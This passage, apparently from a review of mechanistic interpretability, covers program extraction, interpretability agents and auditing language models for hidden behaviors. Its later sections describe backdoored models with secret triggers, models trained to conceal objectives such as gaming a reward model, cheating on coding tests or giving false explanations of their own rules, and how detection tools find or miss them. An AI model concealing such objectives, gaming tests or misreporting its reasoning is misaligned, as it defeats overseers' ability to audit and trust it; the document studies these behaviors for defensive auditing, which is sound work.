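| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

One of the extracted programs copies strings that have no repeated characters. It works like the induction circuit from the first section, and the method found it without anyone proposing it. For strings in which characters can repeat but pairs of characters cannot, the researchers found two different programs, so the same task can lead to more than one algorithm.

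Because the network's activations are linear combinations of the program's variables, the translation also provides an alignment map showing where the network represents each variable, which L* does not. However, the 90% criterion compares only predictions, so testing whether the shortened program's variables play the same causal role in the network would still require interchange interventions.

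Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that a network has no short program to find if it doesn't work on longer inputs. This is plausible, but the method can also fail for technical reasons. On one of the bracket languages, for example, the linear replacement for layer normalization impaired the network. Huang and colleagues also doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, but suggest that language models may contain short subprograms for individual tasks.

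### Agents that read weights

Language models can also do the extraction themselves. In one experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play. Two agents, one using Astra and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then translated the weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

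This network was unusually easy to read because Astra had designed it like a program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and its units behaved like switches. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three new games in the ordinary way and gave Astra the raw weights without any tools. Astra recovered where objects appear on the board but missed most of the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it reported that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player has to hit them.

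Agents do better with tools, but trained weights remain harder than constructed ones. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let Astra write analysis programs and run each network up to 50 times. Astra solved 83% of 1,461 problems, including all 448 in which the weights alone determined the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. It solved 67% of the problems that required finding a property of a network, such as its maximum output, and 65% of those that required judging whether a claim about a network was true. In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani analyzed, Astra had relied on false assumptions without checking them, for example that networks with similar weights behave alike.

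### Agents that explain circuits

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, an agent that starts from a circuit that has already been located. For each component, HyVE records activations, proposes a role, and writes code for an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the proposal fails, HyVE revises it, for up to three rounds.

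Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles they knew from the programs the transformers implement. HyVE had to assign each component to one of five categories and describe what the whole circuit does.

| Language model | Correct category | Correct description of the task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
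| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common category would score 44%. In a smaller sample that the researchers checked by hand, the three strongest models almost always proposed roles that fit their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run.

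General-purpose agents may not test their hypotheses on the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the same Sonnet model. It identified the tasks as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

HyVE also explained the components of a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. It got 8 of the 10 right with Sonnet, 6 with GPT-5.4, and 1 with Gemini. Gemini's usual mistake was to treat a signal that correlates with the answer as a cause of it.

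Published circuits are a less reliable test, because agents may have memorized the answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six published circuits. The agent's explanations often matched those of human researchers, but a version that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well. Claude could also recite the circuit for indirect object identification from memory, including the numbers of its attention heads. Memory doesn't fully explain the agent's performance on this circuit, which fell sharply when the team replaced most of the experimental results with noise.

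The published answers can also be wrong. One attention head labeled a "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time in ordinary text.

Other agents work with individual features. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them with targeted prompts. This produced better explanations than labeling each feature in a single step. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten agent configurations on research tasks with sparse autoencoders. The best configurations came close to an expert baseline at separating a concept from similar ones, but were far behind at using features to steer a model's text. Barez and colleagues note that tools for examining a model's internals have not yet given interpretability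 agents a clear advantage over studying behavior alone.

### Finding a hidden graph with few experiments

Researchers know the true algorithm of very few trained networks, so they also test agents on artificial causal models. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) gave agents small datasets with four to seven variables and allowed them a limited number of hard interventions. They compared the agents with a baseline that runs the PC algorithm and then intervenes on the variable with the most undirected edges. Precision is the share of proposed arrows that are correct, recall is the share of true arrows found, and F1 combines the two.

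| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrong edges per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with the simple rule | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.27 |
| Random graph | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.18 |

GPT-5.4 did no better than a random graph, and Sonnet scored higher without interventions (36.1%) than with them. PC left out many arrows, but those it included were usually correct. The language models added arrows more freely.

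More recent models still often fail at this kind of investigation. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to repair simulated systems, such as a failing greenhouse, using at most 15 experiments on about 25 controls. The controls had realistic names but randomly assigned causal roles, so background knowledge didn't help much. GPT-6 Astra found both a working repair and the right causal explanation in 43% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. When there were two independent causes, Astra found a working repair in only 6% of cases, and the other two models in 2% or less.

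Agents can also predict a system's behavior well without identifying its mechanism. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 learned from observations of a six-variable system and then predicted the outcome of a new case with 92% accuracy, but the causal graph it inferred had an F1 of only 0.47. When it could also choose interventions, its accuracy fell to 80%, while the F1 rose to 0.80. Agents typically stopped after using about half of their interventions. Requiring them to check their hypothesis against the data raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

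These scores don't directly predict how well the same methods would work on neural networks. An agent can intervene on a network thousands of times without measurement error, which removes much of the difficulty. PC would also lose its advantage, because deterministic activations violate its assumptions. But stopping early and overlooking a second cause would be just as harmful in a network, where several components often contribute to one behavior.

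### Why a guess needs no guarantee

An agent's proposal has no identifiability guarantee like those in earlier sections, because it may come from an existing paper or a loose analogy. But an interchange intervention tests a proposal the same way wherever it came from, so no guarantee is needed if the test is strict enough.

A strict test must be able to reject every candidate, which a test that only ranks them cannot do. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026), a language model proposes several causal graphs and then predicts the effects of interventions. A separate program updates the probability of each graph G:

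new probability of G ∝ old probability of G × (1 − η if G predicted the answer, otherwise η)

Here η is the error rate of the answers. Roy and Parbhoo give a convergence theorem, but it assumes that the true graph is among the candidates. Their bound on the number of rounds is also too low. For 16 graphs and η = 10%, it gives two rounds, but two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four graphs.

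If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, a false one can still reach a high probability. In the addition network, suppose L3 carries only x, but an agent has proposed only x + y and y + z, each with a probability of 50%. With the base [1, 3, 5] and the source [4, 5, 6], the network returns 12 after the swap, as y + z predicts. With η at 10%, the probability of y + z rises to 90%. With the source [4, 5, 7], the network again returns 12, but x + y predicts 14 and y + z predicts 13. Both are wrong, so they are penalized equally and y + z stays at 90%. Interchange intervention accuracy would reveal the problem, because it scores each candidate separately and y + z has failed one of its two tests.

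The more candidates an agent proposes, the more likely it is to accept a wrong one. If each wrong candidate independently has a 1% chance of passing, an agent that tries 300 of them has a 95% chance of accepting at least one. The final test therefore needs new inputs and a restricted alignment map, and even then a different algorithm might also pass. A failed search is only weak evidence that no algorithm fits, because the agent may not have proposed the right one.

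### Algorithms without a familiar name

Agents learn from human writing, so they are most likely to propose algorithms that people have already described. Goworek and colleagues saw signs of this in a game in which an asteroid falls toward a moving spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra described the movement almost exactly, but in all three runs it called the game Frogger and never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. Goworek and colleagues leave open whether Astra relied on familiar games or the layout resembles Frogger.

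Agents can sometimes go beyond familiar examples. In another of the new games, the player stays in the middle row and shoots up or down. Astra found that the network had strong weights for "up" and "down" even though the player never moved in those directions. In one of three runs, it inferred that these actions must do something else and described a "two-directional shooting gallery". In the other two, it compared the game to Asterix, an existing Atari game.

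Program extraction depends less on familiar concepts. MIPS learns from a network's states instead of human code, though it can combine only the operations in its library. The transformer method can keep a learned matrix when no named operation fits. In its sorting program, one such matrix gives the most weight to numbers just above the current one, a rule that a person can read from the matrix. Extraction could therefore give an agent unfamiliar hypotheses to test, at least for networks small enough to decompile.

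## What automatic discovery can offer an audit for unanticipated behavior

Companies audit advanced language models before release to check for harmful behavior. Auditors can test directly for a behavior they suspect, but behaviors that nobody suspects are harder to find. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioral tests miss.

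A discovered causal model can reveal an unsuspected behavior only if the relevant variable is among the candidates, the model gets its causal role right, and somebody recognizes what it means. Suppose a network writes secure code unless the prompt mentions a certain company. The prompts used for discovery may never mention it. The method may find a variable for the company's name but miss its effect on the code's security. Or it may find both the variable and the effect but label the variable "business topics", and the auditor may overlook it.

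### How many prompts it takes to see a trigger

Suppose the company's name occurs in one prompt in a million. The probability that a random sample of n prompts contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

If one prompt in a million contains the name that triggers the behavior, a random sample of 100,000 prompts has about a 9.5% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million prompts. Yet at a billion user prompts a day, about 1,000 will contain the name. When the behavior never appears in 100,000 random prompts, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 prompts in 100,000 cause it. At the same volume of use, that still allows up to about 30,000 cases a day.

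A discovery method also needs many more than one example. The public SAEs described earlier were each trained on at least 4 billion words or word pieces. If each prompt has 500 of these, that is 8 million prompts, and about eight would contain the company's name. SAEs tend to miss features this rare.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows the effect on a model with a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes it comply with harmful requests. Principal component analysis separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the data included 313 triggered prompts. It failed when the data included only 10, even though 10 among several hundred is far more than one in a million.

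Auditors can concentrate on risky topics instead of sampling at random, but this only helps if they have some idea of where the problem is. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary text.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a small sample. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is how often the model would show the behavior if asked that query many times. They found that −log p for the worst query falls by about the same fraction each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 queries produces the behavior 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If this continues, the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behavior about 13% of the time.

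When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method requires someone to name the behavior first, and the test queries must come from the same distribution as the real ones. It also depends on risk rising gradually toward the worst queries. If a trigger set off the behavior abruptly, the other queries would all show near-zero risk and give no warning.

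### A variable that never varies

Identifiability theorems don't help with a trigger that is absent from the data, because observed variation limits what a method can identify (see the section on causal representation learning). In the linear model h = As, let s₃ be the variable for the company's name. If s₃ is zero on every prompt, the third column of A is multiplied by zero, so any direction in that column fits the activations equally well. The data also don't constrain the mechanism that turns s₃ into insecure code. A network with the harmful rule is therefore in the same equivalence class as a network without it, and more prompts that lack the name won't distinguish them.

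The network's weights already determine how it will respond to a trigger that auditors haven't seen. Auditors can therefore try to activate the mechanism behind a harmful response without the trigger, by pushing activations in many directions and watching for harmful outputs. There are far too many combinations of directions to try them all, so finding no harmful outputs is only weak evidence that the network has no such mechanism.

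A harmful output is also hard to interpret, because the intervention may have activated a dormant pathway like those described earlier. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these "hidden pathways" and explains that they can undermine claims about how a network normally works.

Mechanisms that are inactive on ordinary inputs matter to an auditor because a backdoor may be one of them. If pushing the activations in some direction makes the network write insecure code, a real trigger may push them the same way, or no prompt may ever produce such a state. The auditor has to search for a prompt that does. Finding one gives direct evidence of the behavior, even if the causal model was wrong, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

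Researchers can also compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, subtracts the old weight matrices from the new ones and splits each difference into simple parts:

W_new − W_old = Σ σᵢ · uᵢ · vᵢᵀ

Each part is a change that fine-tuning made. When the incoming activations point along vᵢ, the change adds a component along uᵢ with strength σᵢ. WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest changes in each matrix and records how closely ordinary activations align with them. It then flags any input whose alignment falls outside the usual range. Across nine backdoor setups, it flagged 93–100% of the outputs that used the trigger, with a false-alarm rate below 1%, without being given the trigger.

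WeightWatch works as an alarm during use, because it can flag a trigger only once the trigger occurs. For an audit before release, somebody has to interpret the directions. In versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen, Zhong and Raghunathan found signs of fine-tuning on mathematical problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They checked their findings against OLMo's public training data. The method needs the original model. When they analyzed a single model's weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

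Limited-parameter fine-tuning requires an auditor to suspect a particular behavior, but not to know its trigger or have the original model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of the behavior, updating only a small random share of its trainable parameters. They then divide the strength of the resulting behavior by its strength after training all the trainable parameters. If the model already has the behavior in some context, updating a small share should be enough to bring it out.

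One test of the method used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. A large search over prompts had found this behavior, but no cases of the model lashing out angrily or recommending hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. In another test, the training examples were only related to the hidden behavior, and the method still distinguished seven models with planted behaviors from the original model. The method can therefore work even if an auditor's guess about the behavior is somewhat wrong.

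Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also requires the auditor to list possible behaviors instead of possible triggers, and either list can be incomplete. The list of behaviors is probably much shorter, but it omits any behavior the auditor did not anticipate.

### Audits of models with planted behaviors

Researchers test auditing tools by training a model to have a hidden behavior and measuring whether a tool helps an investigator find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this an auditing game. In a well-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the system that rates answers during training. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing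 what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

Some teams succeeded by inspecting which SAE features were active, so unsupervised features can help people find something that nobody has described to them. The audit doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because the teams also had other techniques. It also covered only one model, and the same people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

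*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an agent that can repeat the audit many times. The researchers planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They made four models for each behavior, varying how they planted it and how they trained the model not to confess. The agent could chat normally with each of the 56 models and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The table shows the share of successful audits for some of the tools.

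| Tool added to normal chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many generated texts without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message in many generated conversations | 53.2% |
| Continuing many generated openings of the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Reports on standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. A second language model generates varied prompts for them, which suggests that broader coverage helped the agent. SAEs helped little on any group of models. The five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

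The setup put the SAEs at a disadvantage. The dictionary was made for the original Llama, so it could not include a feature that arose only when the researchers planted the behavior. The agent also saw features from just 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered a behavior that appears only in a particular context.

Relevant features did appear in two cases. One involved a set of models that criticize AI regulation when somebody mentions specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 audits with normal chat and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The SAEs showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the right questions. But with each of two text-only tools, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits.

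Another planted behavior was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was an excellent clue, but the agent didn't recognize what it meant. It asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behavior.

### When all the variables are known

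An audit can also get a variable's causal role wrong even when every candidate variable is visible. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as a car's color and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An agent saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted other decisions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

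| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. When it gave no explanation or a false one, relevance patching worked best, which uses gradients to estimate how much each field affected the answer. SAE features never improved on the ten decisions alone.

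Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. SAE scores predicted whether a field was part of the rule no better than chance, because they mostly reflected which fields the prompt mentioned. Gradient scores reflected which fields affected the decision. This supports the complaint that features show what a network represents but not what it uses. It also favors methods that measure causal effects over methods that only list variables, although relevance patching gained only about four to six points.

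The explanations matter because a tool can appear useful when a simple question would have worked as well. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on a tool's real contribution:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information the tool adds about the model's answer beyond what the decisions, the explanation and the new input already reveal, so it is zero for a tool that only repeats what questioning would reveal. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points.

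### Whether planted behaviors are realistic

A planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models using seven training methods. One was to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. Within each family, the models showed the quirk about equally often, but the success of tools for finding it varied greatly with the training method. Mixing the quirk into the model's normal training usually made it harder to find than adding it afterward.

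The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of the first ones. Activation oracles, language models trained to describe activations in words, identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases in the directly trained models but only 16.3% in the new ones. SAEs gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The strongest results generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a new frontier model may not have.

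We therefore can't use success rates from auditing games to estimate how often an audit would find a natural behavior. Comparisons between tools are more informative, but they can also change with the training method. The models in this study had only about a billion parameters, so we don't know whether the differences are as large in bigger models.

### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that critics of SAEs have often tested them on the wrong tasks, which involve acting on known concepts rather than discovering unknown ones. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features did no better than the original activations at detecting specified concepts in 113 classification tasks. *AxBench* (2025) tested 500 concepts and found that simple methods, including prompting, were better than SAEs at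 both detecting a concept and steering a model toward it.

An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations, so a classifier for a known concept does better with the original activations. A researcher who already knows which concept to add can ask the model to write about it. But neither a classifier nor a prompt can list concepts that the researcher hasn't thought of.

Peng, Movva and colleagues give two examples of such discovery. Movva and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that predict how many people engage with a news headline:

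1. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines.
2. They selected the features that best predicted engagement.
3. A language model compared headlines with high and low values of each feature and named the concept they seemed to share.

Using an SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without one, and raters found them more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method to study how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and interventions confirmed it.

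Unreliable features can also be useful for discovery. If a feature misses half of the headlines about protests, a researcher can still label every headline directly and check whether protests predict engagement. A classifier built on the same feature would miss half of the protest headlines.

Peng, Movva and colleagues discuss two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts. Others think the distinction between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, since some newer SAE methods also do well on known ones. The auditing benchmarks raise a more serious difficulty, because SAEs hardly helped the agent in *AuditBench* even though it had to discover the behavior without knowing what to look for.

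I think the headline study succeeded partly because the researchers had an outcome to predict, engagement, which they could use to decide which of the many features to keep. An auditor looking for an unanticipated behavior has no such outcome, and is left with a long list of features, almost all harmless. One way to create an outcome is to compare two versions of a model and keep the features that distinguish their answers, which researchers have already done with SAEs. This shortens the list but requires a second version of the model, as in the model-organism study.

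Peng, Movva and colleagues also use "unknown" in a limited sense, for a concept that the researcher could not have named as the answer, even if the concept is familiar. A language model can easily label protests or rabbits, but it would probably give a misleading label, or none, to a variable that people have no word for.

### Predicting failures on new inputs

A causal model can also be useful if it shows when a network stops working as expected. Huang and colleagues, whose formula for swapping activations appeared in the first section, used known causal variables to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

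1. The researcher starts with a high-level model of the task and a subspace that carries its key variable.
2. The network runs on a new input, and the researcher records the activations in that subspace.
3. The researcher inserts them into runs on several other inputs that the network answered correctly.
4. The score is the share of these runs that give the answer the high-level model predicts. If 18 of 20 do, the score is 0.9.

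A low score suggests that the network has not computed the variable properly on the new input, so its answer is less likely to be right. Huang and colleagues evaluated these predictions by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The table shows the results on a task in which the network judges whether a price lies between two bounds, before and after a change in the currency format.

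| Method | Original format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| The network's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The probe was the best predictor on familiar inputs but lost most of its predictive value when the inputs changed slightly. It had learned signals that correlate with correct answers, while counterfactual simulation tests a variable that helps produce them. Across ten tests with changed inputs, counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in eight and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

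The advantage depends on knowing how to identify the answer in the network's output. A version that compared only the first words of the output scored just 0.624 after the currency change. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, the method did slightly worse than the network's confidence. Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions share little except their multiple-choice format, so the high-level model captures only a small part of how the network answers them.

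Counterfactual simulation is most attractive to an auditor because it needs no examples of wrong answers, so it could flag a failure that nobody has seen. In the coding example, suppose the auditor has a good model of how the network normally chooses secure code. If the company's name makes the network bypass that mechanism, the swapped runs should still produce secure code, and the mismatch with the network's actual output would be a warning. The study did not test this, because none of its five tasks includes such a trigger.

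The method can only flag inputs that somebody runs, so it doesn't solve the coverage problem. But a single occurrence might be enough for it, whereas an SAE needs many. The method also needs a correct high-level model, and Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research. We don't know whether an automatically discovered model would predict failures equally well. Predicting failures would be a good test of such a model, because one that merely fits the training inputs should do badly. High IIA alone is not enough for good predictions. Some variables in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

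### What an audit report should state

A company that relies on a discovered model needs to know what the discovery method assumed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers often report a good test score instead of stating the assumptions behind a causal claim. Earlier sections showed how reporting a high IIA without those assumptions can mislead.

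Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on the assumptions that its causal claims required, though six discussed some of them elsewhere. Two people also coded a larger sample of 30 papers and found no such section, but they saw only abstracts and basic details, so they could have missed one in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions.

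Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from economics, where authors routinely say why their data support a causal conclusion. They ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the result changes without it, or say what finding would count against it.
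5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

One objection is that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that authors who make no causal claims can just describe what they observed. Another objection is that such sections could become a formality, which seems like a real risk. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions and tests from a completed checklist.

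An audit report needs two further items, because its readers will use it to decide whether a model is safe. One is the equivalence class, which Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to name. The other is the range of inputs the audit covered. For the coding network, the report could include the following:

- Assumptions: the alignment map is a rotation, and every variable has an anchor. The auditor repeated the search with new random seeds and tested the result on companies that played no part in it. Different variables in each run would have counted against the model.
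- Equivalence class: the evidence determines the variables up to order and scale. However, the company's name and its industry always changed together in the data, so the report can't say which of them affects the code. If the class also includes a model in which neither does, the report has to say so.
- Inputs covered: the auditor drew 100,000 English prompts at random from real traffic and found no insecure code. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 such prompts in 100,000 cause it. The result doesn't cover other languages, deliberately chosen triggers, or activation states that appeared only under intervention.
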